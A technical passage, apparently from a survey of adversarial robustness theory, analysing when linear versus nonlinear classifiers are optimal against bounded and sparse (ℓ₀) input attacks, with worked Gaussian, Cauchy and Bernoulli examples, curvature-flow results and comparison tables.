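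Feo, Posteraro and Roberto (2014), in *Quantitative isoperimetric inequalities for log-convex probability measures on the line*, study a family of densities that includes this one and find that stability can fail. At probability 1/2, two differently shaped sets both have the smallest boundary measure, and a set can have a very small deficit while being far from the sets it is compared with. For equally common classes with this noise, the contraction argument still proves that the midpoint threshold is the best robust rule, because it compares the two classes at each point instead of finding the best shape for each class alone.

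### What follows for neural networks

Dobriban and colleagues conclude from their theorem that deep networks with complicated decision regions must be essentially linear to be even approximately optimal under attack, and that in this setting the networks' expressivity "does not bring any clear benefits".

Nonlinear rules cannot lower the smallest achievable robust risk. This follows from the earlier result that a linear rule already reaches it, so Theorem 4.3 is not needed for the proof. Even a network with unlimited size and training data could only match that linear rule.

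For two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, a nearly best network must also be "essentially linear", if that means it agrees with a linear rule with high probability. The density bound proves this, but Theorem 4.3 does not. The network can still have a curved boundary and extra decision regions where data are rare.

The conclusion also depends on the data being Gaussian, and Dobriban and colleagues limit their remark to "this particular case". The advantage of larger networks in Mądry and colleagues' digit experiments does not contradict it, because images of ten digits are not two Gaussian clouds of the same shape.

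## When the two classes differ in shape

The results so far for Gaussian classes assume that both classes have the same covariance matrix. If the matrices differ, the Bayes rule has a curved boundary or several boundaries, and the best robust rule usually does too. In the examples below, using a linear rule instead increases the robust risk by anywhere from less than a tenth of a percentage point to more than 20 points.

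### The first check

The likelihood ratio at an input x is the density of class +1 divided by the density of class −1. The Bayes rule predicts +1 where this ratio exceeds (1 − π)/π, where π is the share of class +1. If the ratio depends only on one weighted sum wᵀx and always rises with it, the Bayes rule is linear for any class shares. If the ratio depends on one weighted sum but both rises and falls, the boundary can consist of several parallel planes. If it depends on more than one weighted sum, the boundary is generally curved.

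For Gaussian classes with covariance matrices Σ₊ and Σ₋, the log-likelihood ratio contains the term ½ · xᵀ(Σ₋⁻¹ − Σ₊⁻¹)x, which is zero for every x only if the two matrices are equal.

With an attacker, we apply the check to the contracted problem. If the Bayes rule for that problem is a half-space, and the constant shift is the worst attack against that half-space, then the half-space is an optimal robust rule, whatever the densities. If the Bayes rule is curved, the argument fails.

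### Equal means and unequal variances

Suppose class +1 follows N(0, 1), class −1 follows N(0, 9), and the two are equally likely. The means don't distinguish the classes, but inputs far from zero probably belong to class −1, which has the larger variance. The Bayes rule predicts +1 when |x| is below 1.57 and has a standard risk of 25.8%.

An attacker with ε = 0.3 raises this rule's risk to 33.5%. In the best interval, the right endpoint b meets the same condition as the best thresholds earlier: the density of class +1 at b − ε equals that of class −1 at b + ε, each weighted by class share. Frank solves this condition for any two Gaussian classes with equal means. If σ₊ is the smaller standard deviation, and u and v are the sum and difference 1/σ₊² ± 1/σ₋², then

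b = (εu + √(4ε²/(σ₊²σ₋²) + 2v · ln(πσ₋/((1 − π)σ₊)))) / v.

In the example, b = 1.96 and the interval's robust risk falls to 32.3%. The best single threshold, also at b, has a robust risk of 41.1%. It separates out only one side of the wide class, so it improves on a constant answer exactly half as much as the interval does.

The contraction bound is not useful here, because shifting each class by 0.3 in opposite directions gives a lower bound of 25.4%, which is less than the smallest standard risk. The attacker does better by moving narrow-class inputs away from zero on both sides and wide-class inputs towards it, which a constant shift cannot do.

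In *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, Pydi and Jog (2019) prove that the interval is best. They split the line into five regions and match inputs from one class with inputs from the other that the attacker can move to the same point.

- In each outer region, they pair every narrow-class input beyond b − ε with a wide-class input 2ε further out. There are always enough partners, because the wide class has the heavier tail.
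- In the middle region, the narrow class is denser, so they pair every wide-class input with a narrow-class input at the same place.
- In the two regions between, both classes have equal probability, and matching inputs in order never requires a distance above 2ε.

The matched pairs make up 64.6% of each class. By the matching bound described earlier, no rule has a robust risk below half of that, 32.3%.

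### When the best rule becomes constant

For equally common Gaussian classes with different variances, and any means, Pydi and Jog show that the best rule has two finite thresholds at every ε, so it never becomes constant. With equal variances, it becomes constant once ε reaches half the distance between the means. When the variances differ, the wide class (labeled −1) is still denser than the narrow class far enough out in the tails after the attack, however strong the attacker. Answering −1 there is therefore better than always answering +1. Because the classes are equally common, always answering −1 is no better than always answering +1, so neither constant rule is best.

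The remaining advantage over a constant answer, which has a robust risk of 50%, can be tiny. In the example with variances 1 and 9, the best interval has a robust risk of 43.2% at ε = 1 and 49.1% at ε = 2. Because the best rule is unique at every ε, adversarial training with a convex loss leads to it, according to *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*.

This result depends on the two classes being equally common. Frank states that for equal means the interval is best at every ε as long as the narrow class has the higher weighted peak, but this can fail if the narrow class is rarer. If it makes up 40% of the data in the example, always answering −1 has a risk of 40% and beats the best interval once ε exceeds about 0.46. At that point the best rule jumps from an interval about 3.7 units wide to a constant, which is linear but misclassifies every point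 in the narrow class.

Bounded data behave differently. Pydi and Jog also study triangular densities, which fall in a straight line from a peak to zero on both sides. Suppose the narrow class extends from −1 to 1 and the wide class from −2 to 4. With a weak attacker, the best rule answers "narrow" on an interval. But the wide class extends only 1 unit beyond the narrow class on the left, and an attacker with ε = 0.5 can eliminate that difference. From ε = 0.5 on, a single threshold on the right is best. Here a stronger attacker does make a linear rule optimal, and the rule remains useful.

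Frank proves a related result for data on a line. If the data fill an interval and both classes occur throughout it, the number of separate pieces in each decision region never increases as ε grows.

### Heavy tails and unequal class sizes

Two classes with exactly the same shape can still require a curved rule if their noise is heavy-tailed and one class is more common than the other.

Let the classes follow multivariate Student t distributions in d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ. Their densities are proportional to (1 + ‖x − m‖²/ν) to the power −(ν + d)/2, where m is the centre. A smaller ν means heavier tails, and ν = 1 gives the Cauchy distribution. The weighted densities are equal where

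ν + ‖x + μ‖² = k · (ν + ‖x − μ‖²), with k = ((1 − π)/π)^(2/(ν + d)).

If the classes are equally common (k = 1), the squared terms cancel and the boundary is a plane. Otherwise the boundary is a sphere with centre Kμ and squared radius (K² − 1)‖μ‖² − ν, where K = (k + 1)/(k − 1). The Bayes rule predicts the rarer class only inside the sphere, because far from both class centres the two densities are almost equal and the more common class is more likely in every direction. If the squared radius is negative, the Bayes rule never predicts the rarer class.

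On a line, the sphere reduces to two points. For Cauchy classes centred at −2 and 2, with 40% of inputs in class +1, the Bayes rule predicts +1 only between 0.25 and 19.7. Against an attacker with ε = 0.5, the best robust rule predicts +1 only between 0.22 and 24.7. This rule is nonlinear, but its upper threshold is so far out that the best single threshold does almost as well, with a robust risk of 18.5% compared with 18.4%.

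### When the Bayes rule fits one class too tightly

The Bayes rule can be very fragile when the class variances differ greatly. Suppose the two classes are equally common and both have mean 0, but class +1 has standard deviation 0.01 and class −1 has standard deviation 1. The Bayes rule predicts +1 when |x| is below 0.030 and misclassifies only 1.3% of inputs. An attacker with ε = 0.05, a twentieth of the wide class's standard deviation, can push every input of class +1 out of this interval. The rule's robust risk is 53%, worse than the 50% from always predicting the same class.

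Widening the interval to 0.080 on each side reduces the robust risk to 5.3%, because few wide-class inputs lie near zero. The best single threshold has a robust risk of 27.7%. The better response to the Bayes rule's fragility is therefore to keep the nonlinear shape and leave a margin around the thin class, rather than switch to a linear rule.

The same thing can happen in data with many features if one class varies very little along a direction where the other varies a lot. The Bayes boundary then runs close to the thin class on both sides.

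### How much a linear rule loses

Unequal covariances do not always justify a nonlinear rule. García Trillos and Murray use the example of N(0, 1) against N(2, 4), with equal shares. The Bayes rule assigns the interval from −2.57 to 1.24 to the narrow class. With ε = 0.3, the best interval runs from −3.37 to 1.48. The left threshold, which makes the rule nonlinear, lowers the standard risk by 0.30 points but lowers the robust risk at ε = 0.3 by only 0.06 points.

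The contraction bound holds for any densities, so it can show that a linear rule is good enough even when the bound is not the exact minimum. No nonlinear rule can improve on the best linear rule by more than the difference between the linear rule's robust risk and the bound. The table compares the four examples. Its last two rows use a shift of zero, so the bound is the smallest standard risk.

| Classes | ε | Lower bound | Best rule | Best single threshold |
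|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) and N(2, 4), equally common | 0.3 | 27.7% | 28.7% | 28.8% |
| Cauchy at 2 and −2, shares 40% and 60% | 0.5 | 18.3% | 18.4% | 18.5% |
| N(0, 1) and N(0, 9), equally common | 0.3 | 25.8% | 32.3% | 41.1% |
| N(0, 0.0001) and N(0, 1), equally common | 0.05 | 1.3% | 5.3% | 27.7% |

In the first two rows, the bound alone shows that a nonlinear rule could gain at most 1.1 and 0.2 points, respectively. In the last two rows, the bound allows a large gain, and a nonlinear rule does achieve one.

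The comparison also works with many features. A linear rule that answers +1 when wᵀx is above c has robust risk

π · Φ((c + h(w) − wᵀm₊)/s₊) + (1 − π) · Φ((h(w) − c + wᵀm₋)/s₋)

for Gaussian classes with means m₊ and m₋. Here h(w) has the same meaning as before, and s₊ and s₋ are the standard deviations of wᵀx in the two classes. One minimises this over w and c, then subtracts the smallest standard risk after any allowed constant shift. If the difference is too large to ignore, a quadratic rule is the natural next candidate, with its boundary adjusted for the attacker.

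### Robust risk as error plus boundary length

In the examples on a line, the attacker moves thresholds or removes them. With more features, the boundary can also change its shape. An identity proved by Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, helps to explain how:

robust risk = standard risk + ε · perimeter.

The perimeter is the probability, divided by ε, that the rule labels an input correctly but the attacker can push it across the boundary. This identity holds for every rule, every pair of classes and any distance used to limit the attacker. For a small ε and smooth densities, the perimeter under a Euclidean attacker is close to the length of the boundary (its area in three dimensions), weighted by the density of the data at each point. A boundary through a sparse region therefore has a small perimeter even if it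 is long.

In the example with variances 1 and 9, the Bayes rule's boundary term, ε times its perimeter, is 7.75 points. The best robust rule's standard risk is one point higher, but its boundary term is 5.44 points because its endpoints lie where data are sparser.

The identity also makes the best rule easier to compute. Bungert and colleagues replace the region S₊ with a function that takes values between 0 and 1, which turns the search for the best region into a convex problem. Thresholding an optimal function at almost any level gives a best region. On a grid of points in two or three dimensions, the convex problem is a linear programme.

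*Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022) gives conditions under which the best robust rules approach a Bayes rule as the attacker's strength shrinks to zero. If there are several Bayes rules, the limit is one with the smallest weighted perimeter.

### How the boundary moves as the attacker gets stronger

García Trillos and Murray (2020), in *Adversarial Classification*, start from the Bayes rule and track how its boundary moves as ε grows from zero. In one dimension, they differentiate the condition that the weighted densities at b − ε and b + ε are equal, where b is a threshold. This gives a separate differential equation for each threshold, which standard software can solve without searching over rules. They prove that, under mild assumptions, the resulting rule is the best of all rules for small enough ε.

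As ε increases from zero, each threshold first moves towards lower total density. In the example with variances 1 and 9, the positive threshold starts at 1.57 and initially moves outwards at a rate of 1.25 per unit of ε. A linear estimate for ε = 0.3 gives 1.95, close to the exact value of 1.96. At that ε, the threshold has moved by about 0.39, more than the 0.3 by which the attacker can move an input.

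In more dimensions, curvature also matters. Write f₊ and f₋ for the class densities and ρ = πf₊ + (1 − π)f₋ for the total density. Let ∂ denote the rate of change in the direction pointing straight out of S₊, and let H be the sum of the boundary's principal curvatures, which is (d − 1)/r for a ball of radius r in d dimensions. At ε = 0, the boundary moves outwards at speed

−(∂ρ + ρH) / ((1 − π)∂f₋ − π∂f₊).

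García Trillos and Murray print the denominator of the general formula with the opposite sign, but their one-dimensional formula and worked example agree with the sign used here. The denominator is positive and measures how quickly the more likely label changes across the boundary. Where this change is quick, the boundary hardly moves. The term ∂ρ pushes the boundary towards sparser data, and the term ρH pulls in bulges and fills in dents.

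One example isolates the effect of curvature. The data are spread evenly over a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, and the chance of label −1 equals the distance from the centre, so the Bayes region for class +1 is a ball of radius 1/2. Because the total density is constant, only curvature moves the boundary, and the radius shrinks at a rate of d − 1.

In the plane, for example, the best radius falls from 0.5 without an attacker to 0.44 at ε = 0.05 and 0.35 at an ε of about 0.089. Beyond that, always answering −1 beats every disc with the same centre. The boundary stays a circle until it disappears, and never straightens into a line.

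Curvature and density can also pull in opposite directions. Extend the example with variances 1 and 9 to d independent features, so that the classes follow N(0, I) and N(0, 9I). The Bayes region for the narrow class is a ball with squared radius 2.47d. From the formula, its radius initially changes at a rate of

1.25 − 0.91 · (d − 1)/d

per unit of ε. This is 1.25 on a line and 0.79 in the plane, and it approaches 0.34 as the number of features grows. Curvature slows the expansion without reversing it. The best robust region is therefore larger than the Bayes region and its boundary is flatter at each point, but it is still a ball.

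In higher dimensions, García Trillos and Murray show that a smooth solution of the full equation, if one exists, gives the best rule for small ε. A smooth solution may not exist if the Bayes boundary has corners, and the boundary can have corners even when both densities are smooth. The 2026 bounds by Morris, Murray and Stinson, described earlier, also cover boundaries with corners.

For larger ε, a weaker guarantee holds that does not need a smooth solution. Frank shows that some best rule has a region S₊ that is a union of balls of radius ε, so S₊ has no spikes or islands too thin to contain such a ball. Another best rule has the same property for S₋. These rules may still have any number of bends wider than such a ball.

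### Repeated training and curvature flow

The formula above describes the boundary's first movement away from the Bayes rule. *A mean curvature flow arising in adversarial training* (Bungert, Laux and Stinson, 2024) follows the boundary for longer, using a modified procedure with many rounds. The procedure starts from the Bayes rule, and each round selects a region that balances having a small perimeter against staying close to the previous region. The penalty for differing from the previous region is larger at points further from the old boundary. Without this distance weighting, the procedure would stay at a smooth starting region whenever ε is small.

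If each round uses a small ε and there are T/ε rounds, the boundary approximately follows weighted mean curvature flow for a time T. In this flow, each point of the boundary moves inwards at speed

H + ∂(ln ρ),

with the same outward direction as before. Ordinary mean curvature flow has only the first term and reduces the boundary's length as fast as possible. The second term accounts for the density of the data. Bungert and colleagues prove convergence as ε shrinks to zero for a Bayes region with a smooth boundary, inside a bounded convex domain where the total density is smooth and stays above a positive minimum. The result holds until the flow first breaks down, for instance because a region vanishes, splits in two or reaches the edge of the domain.

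This theorem supports the idea that training against attacks shortens the decision boundary, but it concerns the modified, multi-round procedure. Ordinary adversarial training always compares the rule with the original labels, which hold the boundary in place wherever the classes differ clearly. The multi-round procedure compares each region only with the one from the previous round, so the boundary can move much further from the Bayes rule.

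Even this flow may not end at a flat boundary. Suppose the total density in the plane is standard normal near the boundary, and the boundary is a circle of radius r around the origin. Curvature pulls the circle inwards at speed 1/r, and the falling density pushes it outwards at speed r. At r = 1 the two effects cancel and the circle does not move. A smaller circle shrinks to a point, and a larger one expands.

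## When the attacker may change a few coordinates by any amount

The method for finding the best linear rule requires the set of allowed changes to be convex. The set is not convex for a sparse, or ℓ₀, attacker, who may change any k of the d coordinates by any amount. If k = 1, the attacker may change either the first coordinate or the second, but the average of those two changes alters both, which is not allowed. Sparse attacks are realistic where an attacker can swap a few words in a text or put a sticker on an object in front of a camera. Linear rules fail against them even when both classes are Gaussian with the same shape.

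### Why linear rules fail

If a linear rule gives coordinate i a nonzero weight, a large enough change to xᵢ can put the weighted sum on either side of the threshold, whatever the other coordinates are. The attacker can therefore make the rule mislabel every input.

Every non-constant linear rule therefore has a robust risk of 100%. A constant rule's robust risk is the share of the class it never predicts. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021), in *Robust Classification Under ℓ₀ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, give the robust risk of linear rules as 1/2, but when the classes are equally common, that is correct only for constant rules.

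The proof works only if coordinates can take any value. If the system rejects values outside a fixed range, the attacker can change the weighted sum by at most the width of that range times the sum of the k largest absolute weights. A linear rule that spreads its weight over many coordinates may then be robust.

### The truncated sum

For equally common classes N(μ, Σ) and N(−μ, Σ), Delgosha and colleagues replace the weighted sum with one that leaves out extreme terms.

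1. Choose which coordinates to keep, and compute the Bayes weights w = Σ⁻¹μ for those coordinates alone.
2. Multiply each coordinate of the input by its weight.
3. Drop the k largest and the k smallest of these terms.
4. Add up the rest, and answer +1 if the sum is positive.

Suppose there are ten independent coordinates with variance 1 and means of +1 in class +1 and −1 in class −1, so all the weights are 1. An input from class +1 has the values 2.4, 1.9, 1.6, 1.3, 1.1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3, −0.1 and −0.7, which add up to 9.2. An attacker with k = 1 replaces the 2.4 with −1,000, and the plain sum falls to −993.2. The truncated sum drops the −1,000 and the 1.9, and the remaining eight terms add up to 4.9, so the predicted class is still +1.

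This is also the worst possible attack on the rule. The attacker makes the k largest terms hugely negative, so the rule drops them as the k smallest and then drops the k largest of the remaining terms. This leaves the sum of the d − 2k smallest original terms. No attack can push the truncated sum lower, because changing k numbers moves the j-th smallest value no lower than the old (j − k)-th smallest. The rule therefore labels an input of class +1 correctly under every attack exactly when its d − 2k smallest terms have a positive sum.

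So after the attack, the truncated sum is at least the original full sum minus 2k times the largest absolute term. Delgosha and colleagues prove the same kind of bound with 8k in place of 2k.

The table gives the risks in the ten-coordinate example. The last column comes from the contraction bound, which holds for any set of changes that is symmetric about zero. The best constant shift sets the means of k coordinates to zero, so 10 − k coordinates remain useful.

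| k | Truncated sum, no attack | Truncated sum under attack | No rule can get below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 1.9% | 0.13% |
| 2 | 0.15% | 12% | 0.23% |
| 3 | 0.22% | 39% | 0.41% |

The ordinary Bayes rule errs on 0.08% of unaltered inputs. At k = 1, truncation barely raises that error and lowers the robust risk from 100% to 1.9%. The best possible rule is unknown, and the gap between the last two columns means that a better rule than truncation may exist.

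### Do piecewise linear rules fail too?

Delgosha and colleagues also cite *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples with Small Hamming Distance* (Shamir, Safran and colleagues, 2019) for a stronger claim than it supports. They write that "any piece-wise linear classifier" fails completely against sparse attacks, including neural networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values by zero. If this were true, most standard networks would be useless against these attacks.

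Shamir and colleagues consider a network that turns n input coordinates into m scores, one per class. They freeze all but m coordinates, which leaves a piecewise linear map from m numbers to m numbers. If each linear piece is invertible, an attacker can move the scores step by step towards those of any other input by adjusting only these m coordinates. The attacker can adjust the same coordinates many times, because the only limit is on how many coordinates change. The path can get stuck where two pieces meet, so Shamir and colleagues allow one more coordinate. On a small network for handwritten digits, they found 11 of the 784 pixels that could be changed, with no limit on their values, to make the network classify a 7 as any other digit.

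The argument covers typical networks. Shamir and colleagues call the general statement a "natural conjecture" but give a counterexample to it. If one region contains the points with all coordinates below 1 and another contains the points with all coordinates above 2, an attacker has to change every coordinate to get from one to the other.

The truncated sum is also a counterexample. For any fixed ordering of the terms, it adds up a fixed selection of them, so it is continuous and piecewise linear. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016) proves that a ReLU network of depth at most ⌈log₂(d + 1)⌉ + 1 can represent any such function of d coordinates exactly, so a depth of 5 is enough for ten coordinates. The path argument fails for this network because an attacked term soon becomes extreme and is dropped. The score then no longer depends on that coordinate, so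 the linear piece is not invertible.

A ReLU network can therefore resist sparse attacks, but ordinary training gives it no reason to learn truncation.

### How many coordinates the attacker needs

When d is large, the answer depends on how the signal is spread across the coordinates. Delgosha and colleagues measure each coordinate's signal by νᵢ = μᵢ/σᵢ, its mean in standard deviations, and fix the length of the vector ν at 1. Without an attacker, the best rule then misclassifies 15.9% of inputs for every d. They prove two bounds for independent coordinates.

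- *Upper bound.* If the rule keeps the coordinates in a set F, and ν_F is the part of ν on that set, its robust risk is at most 1/√(2 ln d) + Φ(−‖ν_F‖ + 16k·√(2 ln d)·max|νᵢ|/‖ν_F‖), where the maximum runs over F.
- *Lower bound.* Choose any set A of coordinates. If the attacker may rewrite ln d times the sum of |νᵢ| over A, no rule has a robust risk below Φ(−‖ν_rest‖) − 1/ln d, where ν_rest is the part of ν outside A.

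The lower bound comes from an attack that erases all information in A. Suppose coordinate i has a positive mean in class +1. For an input of that class, the attacker leaves xᵢ unchanged if it is negative. If it is positive, the attacker keeps it with probability exp(−2xᵢμᵢ/σᵢ²), the ratio of the two class densities, and otherwise replaces it with a random number between −1 and 1. The attacker does the same for class −1 with the signs reversed. The coordinate then has the same distribution in both classes, so no rule can use it to tell them apart. The attacker needs to replace a weak feature only about 0.8·|νᵢ| of the time.

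If the signal is spread evenly, every νᵢ is 1/√d, and the attacker can erase all of it by rewriting about 0.8·√d coordinates per input. If k grows like dᵃ, there is a sharp threshold at a = 1/2. Below it, the robust risk of the truncated sum tends to 15.9%, as if there were no attacker. Above it, the robust risk of every rule tends to at least 50%.

The bounds give little information at realistic sizes. With a million coordinates, the first term of the upper bound alone is 19 percentage points. The worst case described above, in which the 2k largest terms disappear, gives much better estimates.

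| d | k | Robust risk of the truncated sum | No rule can get below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 18% | 15.9% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 36% | 15.9% |
| 10,000 | 100 | nearly 100% | 49% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 18% | 15.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 40% | 15.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | nearly 100% | 50% |

So "below √d" has to mean far below √d, because even an attacker who changes √d/10 coordinates more than doubles the error of the truncated sum.

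The square root also depends on each coordinate becoming less informative as d grows. If every new coordinate is as informative as the old ones, as in the ten-coordinate example, the attacker has to change a fixed share of the coordinates to erase the signal. With means of ±1 and variance 1, that share is 68%.

### Discarding the strongest features

The best rule against an attacker who may change every feature by up to ε keeps the strong features and ignores the weak ones. If the attacker may instead change only a few features, but by any amount, it can be better to ignore the strong features and keep the weak ones, because the attacker can rewrite a strong feature as easily as a weak one and do more damage.

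Suppose 20 features have mean 0.5, another 10,000 have mean 0.02, all have variance 1, and k = 10. A truncated sum over all the features has a robust risk of about 24%, because the attack can remove nearly every strong feature that points to the correct class. Using only the weak features lowers the robust risk to about 9% but raises the standard risk from about 1% to 2.3%.

For large d, Delgosha and colleagues recommend discarding the features with the largest |νᵢ| until their |νᵢ| values add up to k·ln d. They prove that this is asymptotically optimal for independent features. For correlated features, their upper and lower bounds do not match.

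One of their examples makes discarding strong features seem more necessary than it is. In it, one feature has strength d^(−1/3) and many others have strength about d^(−1/2). Their upper bound allows about d^(1/3) rewrites with the strong feature and about √d without it. But keeping the feature does no harm, because it adds only one larger term to the 2k terms that the attack can remove. Discarding matters when the strong features form a group that the attacker can largely rewrite.

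If the signal is spread over groups of many sizes, there is no sharp threshold. Delgosha and colleagues divide it equally among groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on features. When k grows like d^α with α below 1/2, the smallest robust risk tends to Φ(−√(1 − 2α)). This limit rises steadily from 15.9% at α = 0 to 24% at α = 1/4 and approaches 50% as α approaches 1/2.

### Other noise distributions and learned weights

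Truncation also works without Gaussian noise. In *Binary Classification Under ℓ₀ Attacks for General Noise Distribution*, Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2022) study two equally common classes whose coordinates have mean ±c/√d and independent noise with density f. They replace each weighted coordinate with its log-likelihood ratio, ln f(xᵢ − c/√d) − ln f(xᵢ + c/√d), and truncate the sum as before. The threshold is again √d changed coordinates, and below it the robust risk tends to Φ(−c√J), the same limit as without an attacker. J is the Fisher information of the noise, the mean of (f′/f)², which measures how easily a small shift can be detected.

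The theorem requires a smooth density f that is positive everywhere, and it requires the slope of ln f to grow only slowly across the largest of d draws. Delgosha and colleagues show that every density of the form exp(polynomial) qualifies if the polynomial has even degree and a negative leading coefficient.

Truncation is unnecessary for some noise distributions. For example, the log-density of standard logistic noise has a slope between −1 and 1, so each log-likelihood ratio lies between −2c/√d and 2c/√d. Changing k coordinates then shifts the full sum by at most 4ck/√d, which is negligible if k is far below √d. The ordinary Bayes rule for this noise is nonlinear and already limits each coordinate's influence.

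In practice, one has to learn the weights from data. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) builds truncation into neural networks and shows that a single truncated layer is nearly optimal in the Gaussian model. *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ₀-Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that, in experiments, networks with truncated sums in the first layer became robust through adversarial training, without knowledge of the class distributions. It studies how well such training generalizes to new inputs.

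### Estimating the attack before deciding

Researchers have also proposed nonlinear rules for attackers against whom a linear rule is already optimal. *Generalized Likelihood Ratio Test for Adversarially Robust Hypothesis Testing* (Puranik, Madhow and Pedarsani, 2021) considers an attacker who may change every coordinate by up to ε. For each class, its rule finds the allowed change that would best explain the input if it came from that class, then picks the class with the better explanation.

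For Gaussian noise of equal variance in every coordinate, this rule subtracts each class mean from the input, moves each difference towards zero by ε, stopping at zero (soft-thresholding), and adds up the squares. It then picks the class with the smaller total. The best linear rule instead soft-thresholds the class means, before using the input.

The test maximises the likelihood of the class and the attack together, which is different from minimising the robust risk. Since a linear rule reaches the smallest robust risk, the test cannot beat it against the full attack. The test can do better against a weaker attack, because it still uses the weak features that the linear rule leaves out.

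Puranik and colleagues prove that the constant shift is also a worst attack against the test, even when the attacker sees the noise. They argue that the test performs almost as well as the best linear rule when the noise is small, and report simulations in which it is competitive. The table gives the error rates for two of their examples, both designed for ε = 1. In the first, two features have mean 1.1, eighteen have mean 0.9, and the noise has standard deviation 1. In the second, one feature has mean 2, nine have mean 0.5, and the noise has standard deviation 0.5. The figures for the test are approximate.

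| Example | Actual change per feature | Best robust linear rule | Likelihood ratio test | Bayes rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 6.0% | below 0.1% | 0.002% |
| First | 0.5 | 20% | 4% | 2.9% |
| First | 1 | 44% | 60% | 63% |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.13% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Second | 1 | 2.3% | 9% | 58% |

With large noise, the test behaves much like the Bayes rule. It is far better than the robust linear rule against weak attacks, but worse than random guessing against the full attack. With smaller noise, it gives real protection, though its error under the full attack is still four times that of the linear rule. The test suits someone who expects most attacks to be weaker than the design limit, but the linear rule is the right choice for a guarantee at that limit.

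The same method gives another nonlinear rule for sparse attackers. For each class, the rule drops the k coordinates that fit that class worst. It then picks the class whose mean is closer on its remaining coordinates.

### When only most changes have to be harmless

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) studies random changes instead of worst-case ones. It counts a rule as failing on an input only if more than a share ρ of the allowed changes lead to a wrong label. For two Gaussian classes with Σ = I and changes drawn uniformly from a ball of radius ε, the paper finds that the best linear rule is the earlier robust rule with ε replaced by a smaller distance v.

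A random change moves the input farther than a distance v in a given direction with probability ρ. A linear rule misclassifies a correctly labelled input only if the change carries it across the boundary, so the rule passes the test on every such input that is at least v away. The distance v is ε at ρ = 0 and zero at ρ = 1/2, where we get back the Bayes rule.

In high dimensions, a random change is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction, so v shrinks roughly in proportion to ε/√d. In the running example, each mean is at distance 2 from the midpoint. With ε = 0.5 and ρ = 1%, v is about 0.11 in 100 dimensions, and the rule fails on 3.0% of inputs. In 10,000 dimensions, v is about 0.012 and the failure rate is 2.3%, almost the same as the standard risk. Against a worst-case attacker, the failure rate is 6.7% in any dimension.

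Robey and colleagues prove optimality only among linear rules, but a nonlinear rule could do little better. From any rule, we can build a second one that gives each input the label the original rule gives to most of its allowed perturbations. If ρ is below 1/2, the second rule is correct wherever the original passes the test. The original rule's failure rate is therefore at least the smallest standard risk any rule can achieve, and in 10,000 dimensions the best linear rule's failure rate is within 0.1 percentage points of that minimum.

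This weaker requirement gives no protection against a real attacker. The next table shows results by Robey and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, when the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

| Training method | Correct on unaltered images | Correct under at least 99% of random changes | Correct under a simulated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
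| Adversarial, with the method of Mądry and colleagues | 84.4% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| Probabilistic | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

The probabilistic method is the best of the three against random changes and keeps nearly all the accuracy of ordinary training, but the simulated attack defeats it on almost every image.

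## When the robust signal is not a weighted sum of the inputs

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a weighted sum. A linear rule that is accurate only because it combines thousands of weak signals is therefore fragile. For some data, a nonlinear rule keeps almost all its accuracy under an attack that defeats every linear rule.

Linear rules can fail under attack when the class means are close together relative to the size of the attack. As before, μᵢ is half the difference between the two class means of input i. The margin of a linear rule with weights w is how far the weighted sum lies on the correct side of the threshold. Averaged over the two classes, the margin is wᵀμ, which is at most the largest |μᵢ| times the sum of the absolute weights. An attacker who may change every input by up to ε can lower the margin by ε times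 the same sum. So once ε exceeds the largest |μᵢ|, every linear rule has a negative average margin under attack. The same is true when the attacker's change is limited to Euclidean length ε and ε exceeds the Euclidean length of μ.

At this attack strength, no rule does better than a constant answer for two Gaussian classes of the same shape, but a nonlinear rule may still work for other data.

*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) applies the same comparison to single inputs. If the margin exceeds ε times the sum of the absolute weights, no allowed change can alter the label. With several classes, the condition must hold against each competing class.

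### Many weak binary inputs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied the Bernoulli model, in which each of d inputs is either +1 or −1, in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. They based it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose pixels are nearly all black or white. The two classes are equally common, and a hidden pattern assigns a sign to each input. In class +1, each input independently agrees with its assigned sign with probability 1/2 + τ. In class −1, each independently agrees with the opposite sign with the same probability, so every |μᵢ| is 2τ.

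The Bayes rule is linear. It multiplies each input by its sign in the pattern, adds up the results and checks whether the sum is positive. The nonlinear alternative first rounds each input to +1 or −1, whichever is closer, and then applies the Bayes rule. The table gives the risks for 1,000 inputs and τ = 0.05, which means each input agrees with its class's pattern 55% of the time.

| Largest change per input | Linear rule | Signs first |
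|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| 0.05 | 5.6% | 0.07% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.07% |
| 0.15 | 94% | 0.07% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 0.07% |

The weighted sum has an average margin of 100 and a standard deviation of about 31. An attacker can remove all of that margin by changing every input by 0.1. A rule that takes the sign of each input before summing is unaffected by changes smaller than 1, so its robust risk equals the smallest possible standard risk, which no rule can improve on. At ε = 1 the attacker can set every input to zero, which makes the classes identical.

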